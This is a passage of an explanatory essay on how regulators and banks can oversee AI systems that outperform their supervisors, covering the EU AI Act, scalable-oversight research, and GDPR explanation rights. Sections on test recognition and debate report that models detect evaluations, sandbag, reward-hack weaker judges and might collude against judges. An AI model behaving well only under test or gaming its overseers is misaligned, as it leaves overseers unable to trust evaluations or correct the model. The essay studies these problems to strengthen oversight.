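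For loans, the auditor cannot calculate the bottom row, because nobody knows which refused applicants would have repaid. The auditor can still calculate refusal rates and the default rates of borrowers. If borrowers from one group default less often than others with the same score, the model is probably too strict with that group.

The auditor also may not know who belongs to which group, because European law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and other sensitive traits. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), the July 2026 amendments let providers and operators of any AI system use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary. Outsiders still depend on the companies for this data. Rost notes that civil society groups lack the data and documentation to audit high-risk systems independently.

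### Systems that recognise a test

The calculation with 3,000 trials assumes that the system treats a test like any other case, which a general-purpose language model might not do. Suppose it recognised 2,400 of the trials as tests and behaved well in those only for that reason. The other 600 would be the only evidence of its ordinary behaviour, so the supervisor could rule out failure rates above 0.5 per cent (5,000 wrong decisions in a million) rather than above 0.1 per cent. The supervisor probably wouldn't know this had happened.

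AI companies now report this problem in their own models. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) describes a 2026 risk report in which Anthropic said its models might recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic also said models could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, for instance to face less monitoring later.

A supervisor cannot reliably correct for this by assuming that every system does somewhat worse in practice than under test, because some can do better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on an OpenAI study of whether six models respected warnings, both in a test and in roughly comparable real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated,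 and their success seemed to depend most on what they took the test's purpose to be. They succeeded in 61 per cent of the attempts in which they identified the purpose correctly, but in only 23 per cent of those in which they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick.

Researchers could see those guesses because the models wrote them down, but that kind of evidence may not last. Monitoring AI models depends partly on the reasoning they write, and the AI Security Institute has found that monitoring is getting harder. The technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

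Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it, and researchers helped to expose the company by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. A bank's supervisor could similarly draw a random sample of real past decisions from the bank's logs, so the system would have no test to detect. The supervisor would still need a way to tell which of those decisions were wrong.

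### Restricting the use

A regulator can restrict a system's use without knowing how the system works. It needs to know what harm that use could do and whether anyone is using the system that way. The AI Act, for example, bans social scoring and, with limited exceptions, software that infers employees' emotions at work. Legal 500 gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

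A capability gap is less of a problem for bans, but it still causes some difficulties. Lawmakers have to describe a use before they can ban it, and a general-purpose system may do things that nobody thought to describe. They may also struggle to judge the harm a ban does. If a model is better than the officials it would replace, banning it leads to extra mistakes, which a regulator cannot count without being able to evaluate the model. Bans also don't show whether the systems that remain lawful are any good.

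Narrower restrictions are often more useful. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one, called a predetermined change control plan, for medical devices whose software keeps changing. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the manufacturer describe its intended changes, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effects they may have. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission for each.

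The manufacturer of the software that looks for blood clots in lung scans might plan to retrain it every quarter on images from new scanners. It might promise to release an update only if the new version finds at least as many clots as before in a fixed set of scans, with no more false alarms. The agency has to judge whether that is a good test, but it does not have to understand each new version. Rost considers these plans the most transferable of the arrangements in the study, but warns that a system able to recognise the test could stay within the limits only while it is being tested.

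The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the provider specified at the original assessment do not require a new assessment. But the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before accepting it, whereas the provider of a credit model would both set the limits and assess them.

### Rost's comparison of six regimes

Rost examined whether supervision gets worse as systems outgrow their supervisors by asking the same six questions about each of six existing arrangements. The questions are based on requirements that Rost elsewhere applied to an imagined superintelligent ruler. The question about accountability, for instance, is whether an independent body receives information, can demand justifications and can impose consequences. Each answer gets one of four ratings, from strong to failing.

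The table's columns run from the smallest capability gap to the largest. Rost includes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, only because people often propose it as a model for AI.

| Requirement | Sentencing tools in US states | FDA rules for AI devices | EU AI Act | IAEA inspections | UK AI Security Institute | AI companies' voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
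| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
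| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

Excluding the IAEA, the number of strained or failing ratings is 3, 1, 3, 4 and 6 from left to right. Rost finds that legitimacy and non-domination suffer most consistently, and suggests this is because people have to understand something about a decision to accept its justification or contest it, while an authority can switch off a system it does not understand. If so, better institutions could preserve the power to correct AI systems even as the capability gap grows, but would do less for people who want to challenge a decision.

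The evidence for that is thin. Of the same five arrangements, four fall short on legitimacy, four on non-domination, three on accountability, three on resilience, and two on corrigibility. A second analyst could erase much of the difference by changing a couple of ratings. Rost assigned all 36 ratings alone and asks others to repeat the exercise.

Rost's main warning is that the study cannot separate the capability gap from weak institutional design, because the most capable systems come under the newest and weakest arrangements. The FDA dates from 1906 and can order recalls, while the companies' commitments date from 2023 and are voluntary. Ordering the cases by how mature the institution is would fit the results about as well. Rost accepts that the counts without the voluntary commitments, which are 3, 1, 3 and 4, would not support even a hypothesis.

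The first two columns suggest that the design of supervision matters a great deal. The sentencing tools are far simpler than the medical software that the FDA covers, yet their supervision is under more strain. The British institute gets a failing grade for corrigibility because it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model or delay a release, a power Parliament could grant.

Other research has found problems that look harder to fix by law. IAEA inspectors can measure nuclear material without being as capable as the engineers who produced it. AI evaluators can show that a system has an ability, but failing to find one does not prove that the system lacks it.

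### Staff and information

All of this work needs staff, and the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had about 145 in August 2026, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. Only about 35 of them worked on the most powerful models, and Dagens PS reports that this job will probably need more than 150. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives almost the same figure for current staff, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times estimate of about 40 from September. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes 38 additional people, though these may be largely the same team.

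Recruitment has been slow, mainly because EU salaries cannot compete with those at AI companies. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports that the unit for the most powerful models also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025.

National authorities will supervise most of the systems that decide about loans and jobs. They received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that enforcement can begin only where a member state has set up its authority. In March, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for 8 of the 27 states. However, CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* takes its total from an official list that can include regulators of banks, insurers and dozens of product types.

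Europe may have plenty of authorities and still lack people who can evaluate a model. The EU AI Act requires each authority to have adequate technical, financial and human resources, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. If each of the 2,000 authorities hired two specialists, they would need 4,000. Bank supervisors are probably better prepared than most, because they already inspect credit models.

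The FDA has similar trouble. Rost reports that it has cut its workforce by about 15 per cent while device submissions increase.

A regulator with few staff depends more on what companies tell it. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, some about safety and others to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. For certain AI systems, though not for the general-purpose models themselves, a provider may ignore a simple request but risks a fine for a misleading reply. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a provider not to reply until the office issues a formal decision.

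Even complete answers to the regulator would come from the company it supervises. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX* sets out that monitoring after sale follows a plan in the provider's own documentation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from November whose signatories object that the most demanding duties on frontier AI companies depend on the companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

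Regulators have some independent sources. The European Commission can interview a company's employees during an investigation and has opened a channel for whistleblowers, AP reports. It also expects individual complaints to be essential to enforcement, according to its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. But people complain when they can see that something has gone wrong, and an applicant who is refused may not know that someone else's missed payment is on their file. Regulators could also use other AI systems for some of the checking, if they had reason to trust them.

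### The comparison with drugs and aircraft

Regulators have long approved products without fully understanding how they work. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still debate its mechanism. The agency can approve a drug it cannot explain if patients in a trial get better and few are harmed. On this view, a supervisor should likewise judge a credit model by its results.

This is a good reply to the claim that supervision always requires understanding, but aircraft are a weaker example than drugs. Although no single inspector understands every part of an airliner, engineers understand why it flies and why a wing breaks, so the regulator can find someone who can follow each part. There may be no such person for a complex AI model.

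Drug regulators also have evidence that a lender's supervisor lacks. In a randomised trial, researchers see what happens both to patients who receive the drug and to those who do not, while a lender sees what happens only to the people it accepts. A drug stays chemically the same after approval, but a provider may retrain its model every few weeks. Unlike a drug, a model may also be able to detect that it is being tested.

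Aviation failures are hard to miss. When an aircraft crashes, investigators who work for neither the airline nor the manufacturer examine the wreckage and the flight recorders, and other airlines learn from the findings. A wrongful refusal harms one person, who may never find out, and a thousand such refusals can look like routine decisions. Even so, aviation shows the danger of relying on the company. The American regulator had delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

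AI models are easier to study than drugs in one respect, because a supervisor can run the same application through a model a thousand times, changing one fact each time. This shows which facts change the model's decision, but not whether the people it rejects would have repaid. In credit, the closest equivalent to a drug trial is the experiment of lending to 300 randomly chosen refused applicants. A supervisor could require this experiment as a condition of using a model nobody can follow, but would have to decide who pays for the defaults.

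## Can other AI systems do the checking?

A supervisor with too few specialists could use a second AI system to examine a bank's model, but someone must then decide whether to trust the second system. Researchers in "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, hope to get round this problem because mistakes are often easier to recognise than to find. A credit officer with ten minutes for a file may not notice that a missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name. If a second system puts the two dates of birth side by side, the officer can see the mistake in seconds without trusting the system that found it.

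### Critique

In the simplest version, a model called a critic lists flaws in another system's answer, and a person decides which are real. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), language models trained to criticise summaries helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tried the same thing with computer code. To measure how much a critic misses, they paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to record each one. The critic then read the code, quoted the lines it flagged and commented on each. Programmers rated these critiques, and the team used the ratings to train the critic further.

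The trained critic caught substantially more of the planted bugs than experienced programmers, even though the programmers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. But it also reported bugs that did not exist. Programmers who started from the critic's list and could delete or add comments caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

### Debate

The person may be unable to tell when a critic is wrong, but another model may be able to rebut it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debates in which two equally capable models defend opposite answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. If lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, as the proposal assumes, the honest side should usually win, even when the judge could not have worked out the answer alone.

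Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate between AI models with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story but the judges could not. Software marked each of the debaters' quotations that matched the text. After three rounds of argument, human judges chose the right one of two answers 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had no help. AI judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent. A single adviser, which defended the wrong answer half the time, helped less, bringing people to 78 per cent and AI judges to 54. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, but more persuasive lone advisers made them less accurate.

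These judges lacked information that the debaters could give them, whereas a credit officer may have the whole file and still be unable to judge the estimate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their judges were members of the public, the subjects were unfamiliar scientific and technological ones, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and the debaters had no hidden text to quote. Judges chose one of two statements, read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

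The debate percentages match a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. That is a clear improvement, but the group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and its final score of 57.6 per cent is hard to distinguish from guessing in a group this small. Combining several judges' answers, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but letting the judges discuss the debate added nothing.

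Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, made no significant difference to most of the others, and lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. A bank that replaced the human judge with a cheap model could therefore make worse decisions.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest when a weaker AI judge benefits from a critic. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems whose answers software could check. Adding a critic helped in three pairs, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to treat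 its objections as evidence without checking them. One critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a bank could easily test whether its own models meet both conditions before paying for a critic.

### What happens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well supervision works as the supervised system becomes more capable than its supervisor. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. A judge rated J beats a debater rated D with probability 1/(1 + 10^((D − J)/400)). A judge with the same rating as the debater wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about one time in eleven.

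The team gave each model a general rating and separate ratings for judging and arguing. In the main debate test, models with higher general ratings judged better but did not argue more successfully, so a much weaker model could still judge fairly well. The team calculated that supervision by debate would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time when the supervisor's general rating was 400 points below the system's. In three other contests between a supervisor and a system trying to defeat it, the calculated success rate was between 9 and 14 per cent. All four rates were lower for even stronger systems.

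The calculation allows a chain in which a weak system supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Supervision has to succeed at every step, and if each of five steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, all five will succeed only 59 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues also assume that the debaters oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

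A system can also learn to exploit its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems by rewarding it when a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its solutions. The judge accepted more and more solutions while fewer of them were right. Adding a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge to reject the solution, kept the judge reliable for much longer. But when the critic could write at any length, it won almost every time because the judge favoured long arguments, so the researchers had to limit its critiques to 150 words. A provider that tuned its system's explanations to win credit officers' approval would risk a similar result.

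### Proofs that nobody has to follow

AI-written arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong, as the mathematician Terence Tao warned in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*. If mathematicians write a proof in Lean, a programming language made for the purpose, a computer can check every step against the rules of logic, regardless of how persuasive the argument sounds.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks the proof, and that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages so that a bug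 in one is unlikely to recur in another. Several independent programs accepted the proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), although Alpöge does not yet understand all its arguments. People can accept the theorem without following how Claude reached it.

People still have to check that the computer proved the right statement. Anthropic reports that when Claude agents translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, humans wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. A mathematician can check that line, and Anthropic also used software to confirm that it matched the standard version.

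Lean checks only the formal text. In September 2026 OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that the Lean proof takes different steps from the paper. Anders Hansen, who led that study, thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). But anyone who reads the paper to learn why the result is true is reading an argument that Lean did not check. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. Similarly, a certificate that a loan refusal was correct would tell the applicant very little about why.

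### Why a loan refusal has no such checker

To get such a certificate, the bank would first have to state exactly what makes a refusal correct. It could write "the approved model gave this applicant a risk above 8 per cent", and software could confirm that. The check would catch an officer who refused people at 7 per cent, but it would not show that the missed payment on the file was the applicant's, or that an estimate of 11 per cent was sound. The bank cannot learn whether the estimate was sound from someone it never lends to.

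Software also could not prove that 8 per cent is the right cut-off, because that depends partly on a value judgement about how many good borrowers a bank may turn away to avoid one bad loan. Two models could usefully debate the cut-off, but the judge's verdict would be a choice between values, and no later test could show that it was correct. Dismissals also mix questions of fact and value. Checking a door log may settle whether a worker falsified a time record, but not whether a first offence after ten years deserves dismissal.

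The factual parts can still be checked, though the checks fall short of proof. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes accepting a model's answer only after it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on its chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is at most q whatever happened in the earlier checks, the probability that a false claim passes all k checks is at most q to the power k. Three such checks that each miss one false claim in ten would together miss at most one in a thousand. But if a bank consults the same faulty credit record three times, the second and third checks add nothing. The bank could estimate q for a check on someone's identity or income, but it has no comparable check on the estimate of 11 per cent.

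### A critic for the credit officer

The bank could still use a critic to choose which files its officers read. The model in the earlier example is 98 per cent accurate, so it makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions. Suppose the critic also flags 5 per cent of the correct decisions by mistake. As before, the officers correct 60 per cent of the errors they see and spoil 10 per cent of the correct decisions.

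| | Critic finds 70% of errors | Critic finds 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 140 | 40 |
| Correct decisions flagged | 490 | 490 |
| Errors the officers correct | 84 | 24 |
| Correct decisions they spoil | 49 | 49 |
| Net change in correct decisions | +35 | −25 |

Reviewing every file produces a loss of 860. With the better critic, the officers read only 630 files and the result is a small gain. Using the worse critic does harm, and with these figures a critic has to find about 41 per cent of the errors to be worth using.

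An AI critic may miss errors because it makes the same mistakes as the model it is checking. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI models 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was lying. They measured how far errors overlapped on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Models from two different companies scored 0.60, while people and models scored 0.41. Panels of three people were right 62.5 per cent of the time and the model Claude Sonnet 65.3 per cent, but someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78 per cent of the time. Buying the checker from another company is therefore sensible but does not make it independent, and the officers' own judgement may add more than a second model would.

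The officers can lose that independence if they see too much of the AI's output. When Shi and colleagues showed panels of people three possible answers from Sonnet with reasons for each, the panels were right on 20.6 per cent of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, down from 36.7 per cent without help. The comparison was observational, so the help may not explain the whole drop. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found it hard to help human judges who have seen the output of a system that is usually right.

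Showing evidence without a verdict seems to work better. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check factual sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. Search results and quotations from the AI raised accuracy from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent, and did not lower it when the AI's verdict was wrong. When people also saw the AI's verdict and reasoning, they did worse on the sentences the AI had misjudged than people with no help. Two opposing AI write-ups, a short form of debate, neither helped nor hurt. However, the evidence stopped helping as the checkers gained practice. A bank could apply the main finding by having its critic show the officer the two dates of birth without recommending a decision.

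Officers may not learn from experience how far to trust a critic, because an officer who upholds a refusal doesn't find out whether that was the correct decision. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an assistant that was always right or always wrong. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the good assistant 67 per cent of the time and the bad one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the bad assistant persuaded people 48 per cent of the time and the good one 38 per cent.

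### Testing the checker

A regulator could test a critic it doesn't understand by planting errors, as McAleese and colleagues did with code. It might take 200 old loan files, put a known mistake in half of them, such as a wrong income or another person's missed payment, and count how many mistakes the critic finds and how many sound files it flags. Planted mistakes may differ from real ones. In McAleese and colleagues' study, the planted bugs were generally harder for people to spot than naturally occurring ones. A regulator also can't plant an unsound estimate of 11 per cent without knowing what the sound figure would be.

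Inspectors who use a critic should probably record their own opinion first. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers who relied on the same AI critique of a research paper gave it scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four reviewers are too few to prove much, but if every inspector starts from the same critique, the regulator may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

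### Patients who use AI to appeal

The affected person can use an AI assistant too, and some American patients already use one against health insurers. Counterforce Health, a nonprofit in North Carolina, offers a free assistant that reads the insurer's denial letter, searches the patient's policy and outside medical research, and drafts an appeal, according to Kiowa County Press' *AI vs. AI*. Managed Healthcare Executive describes another tool trained on past appeals and medical review decisions. Many more patients could use such tools. Rogin, Mufson and Immell report for PBS that less than 1 per cent of people with Affordable Care Act plans tried to appeal when insurers denied their in-network claims in 2023.

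Insurance suits this kind of help because the policy gives the assistant a written standard to compare with the denial. If the insurer says that a scan needed prior approval and the policy contradicts this, the patient and the insurer's reviewer can both read the two passages, so neither has to trust the assistant. This partly answers Danaher's worry that citizens with AI assistants would defer to them, at least where the assistant points to something they can check.

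An applicant whom a bank refuses on an estimate of 11 per cent has less information to work with. An assistant could compare the credit file with bank statements and draft a request to correct the missed payment. Without access to the model or its record, it could not show that the estimate should have been 7 per cent, though it could easily write a confident letter saying so. The applicant and the officer might both be unable to tell a well-supported letter from an unsupported one. In the conversations Jones and colleagues studied, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with changing someone's mind.

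Because models make letters easy to write, the bank could also receive far more challenges than its officers can read. If it then uses a model to answer them, the officer with the authority to change a decision may never see a letter that identifies a real mistake.

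## What explanation does the law entitle a person to?

An applicant who wants to dispute a refusal first has to find out what it was based on. Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The EU's GDPR has applied since 2018, but lawyers disagreed for years about whether it entitled anyone to an explanation.

### The dispute over the GDPR

Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decisions that Article 22 covers. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide this information around the time they obtain someone's data, and Article 15 lets a person ask for it later. The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, which is not binding and lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have.

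In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of a particular decision. An organisation has to provide the Article 13 information before it makes a decision, so that article can only require a general explanation. Article 15 uses the same words, and they thought it probably meant the same thing. On their reading, the bank would have to describe its credit model to the refused applicant but would not have to explain the 11 per cent.

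Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation were separate, because someone who knows how a system works and what data went into it can work out the result. That is true of a one-page scorecard but much less true of a model that nobody can trace, so it matters a great deal for such models which side was right.

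### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK. The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which rated her as not creditworthy enough for the contract.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency had already told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it went to court arguing that trade secrecy protected anything more. In October 2019 an Austrian court held that this information was not enough. The decision became final, but the City of Vienna refused CK's request to enforce it. The city considered that the agency had done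 its duty, although the agency had disclosed nothing more since the ruling.

CK then took the city to court. The Vienna court noticed that the score the agency had disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal showed the opposite. This was a clear sign that the explanation was false. The court thought the right would be useless if a company could satisfy it with incorrect information.

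The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included the data about CK that the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. In 2022 the court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

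### What the Court decided

The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. Its main reason, close to Selbst and Powles's, was that people cannot properly use their Article 22(3) rights to give their point of view or contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it.

The explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. A leaflet about credit scoring would not be enough, and neither would a reference to equal weighting if the agency had used another method. The Court added that CK could obtain the profile behind the refusal if the agency had withheld it, and that the agency would have to explain why its result differed from the one she had received.

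Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. This makes sense for someone in CK's position, but it may be less helpful to her lawyer or to a statistician working for her, because an explanation that is easy to read can be hard to check. The Court ruled out only the "mere communication" of a formula, which leaves some doubt about whether a person could ask for the formula as well.

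The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed with different data, which is a counterfactual explanation. In the loan example, the bank might tell the applicant that without the missed payment the model would have estimated the risk at 7 per cent and the bank would have approved the loan. The applicant would then know what to dispute. The bank might instead say that an extra €400 a month in income would have been enough. This could be equally true, but the applicant might never hear about the missed payment. The Court did not say which changes an organisation has to mention.

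Paragraph 61 of the judgment is the most important for systems that nobody can follow. It provides that the complexity of the operations cannot relieve an organisation of its duty to explain. The bank therefore cannot answer the applicant by saying that its model has too many connections for anyone to trace. However, Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was secret, not that nobody could understand it, so the Court did not have to consider what an organisation should do if it cannot explain its own system.

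An organisation also can no longer withhold an explanation simply by claiming secrecy. If it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. This procedure is useful against a false explanation, because an official can compare what the agency told CK with what it did. It helps less with complexity, because a judge who receives the weights of a model that its developers cannot trace will not be able to trace it either.

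The CJEU only interprets EU law in such cases. The national court has to decide the dispute itself, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). CK's case therefore went back to Vienna more than five years after an Austrian court first ruled in her favour.

The right is also limited in scope. An organisation clearly owes this explanation only if the decision counts as automated under Article 22. Since the SCHUFA judgment, that can include a credit score that a lender follows closely. In another Austrian case, a consumer association has sued the online shop Universal Versand, which automatically refuses some customers "buy now, pay later" or payment in instalments because of their credit rating. MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025) reports that the CJEU must decide whether such a refusal is an automated decision.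 If it is not, the shop could argue that those customers have no right to this explanation. A bank whose officers really decide for themselves could argue the same.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act's own right to an explanation is meant for decisions that a person may have helped make. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives this right to anyone affected by a decision that an operator bases on output from a listed high-risk system, such as the bank's credit model. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the operator for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

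Article 86 excludes systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure. EU or national law can make further exceptions, and the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. People whom the bank's model refuses automatically would therefore rely mainly on the GDPR, while those refused by an officer who gave the model's estimate real consideration would rely on Article 86.

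An explanation under Article 86 may not tell the applicant much. The bank could write that its model had estimated the risk at 11 per cent, that it refuses applicants above 8 per cent, and that an officer had read the file and agreed. That arguably covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, without explaining why the estimate was 11 per cent. A stricter court might hold that the main elements include whatever produced the estimate. The CJEU reads the GDPR as requiring the operator to explain how the system used the person's data. Article 86 does not expressly require this, so an operator with an opaque model might find it easier to satisfy than the GDPR.

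It is also unclear when the right begins. The requirements for listed high-risk systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, as National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* confirms. But Article 86 is in the chapter on enforcement and remedies, not the one on high-risk systems, and most of the act has applied since 2 August 2026. An applicant could therefore argue that the right already exists. The bank would reply that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules for classifying a credit model as high-risk have been postponed too. The bank's argument seems stronger, so applicants probably can't count on Article 86 before December 2027. Even then, the exemption for unchanged systems already in use could leave many applicants without the right.

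### The Bulgarian cases

As early as November 2024, the Sofia District Court sent the CJEU 17 questions, several of them about Article 86 (*Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA*, 2025). The phone company Yettel was suing a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argued that Yettel's automatic calculation of the fees fell under Article 86, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

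The Sofia court asked whether the customer could learn which algorithm produced the invoices, and whether a judge could demand the source code. It also asked whether national law could still make a customer pay part of the legal costs if the company explained its calculation only after suing the customer for not paying.

These questions are reasonable, but this case is poorly suited to answering them under the AI Act. Phone bills are not among the listed high-risk uses, and software that multiplies minutes by a tariff may not be AI at all. In May 2026, Smith concluded in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither this case nor another Bulgarian one could succeed under Article 86 yet, and that both had problems besides timing.

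The same court later sent a second reference in a case between the same parties. The CJEU rejected it in December 2025 as manifestly inadmissible because the Sofia court had not properly explained why it needed an answer or how the EU rules related to the national law in the case (*Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026).

The other Bulgarian case that Smith discusses is a dispute between two insurers, in which an expert witness used software to prepare a report. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026) describes software that simulates a road accident from data an expert enters. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, the court asks whether Article 86 requires the expert to account for every calculation or only to check the result against professional knowledge. EU Law Radar thinks requiring a full account would make commercial software almost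 unusable in court, because no vendor would disclose so much, while requiring only a check would let the software's licence determine how much anyone can explain.

The CJEU may never reach that question, because Article 86 concerns decisions by an operator, and an expert witness does not decide the case. The Sofia court has also had to ask whether it may request an interpretation of rules that do not apply yet. EU Law Radar lists the case as pending, and none of the three references seems to have produced a ruling on what Article 86 requires.

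### The Dutch authority's view of opaque models

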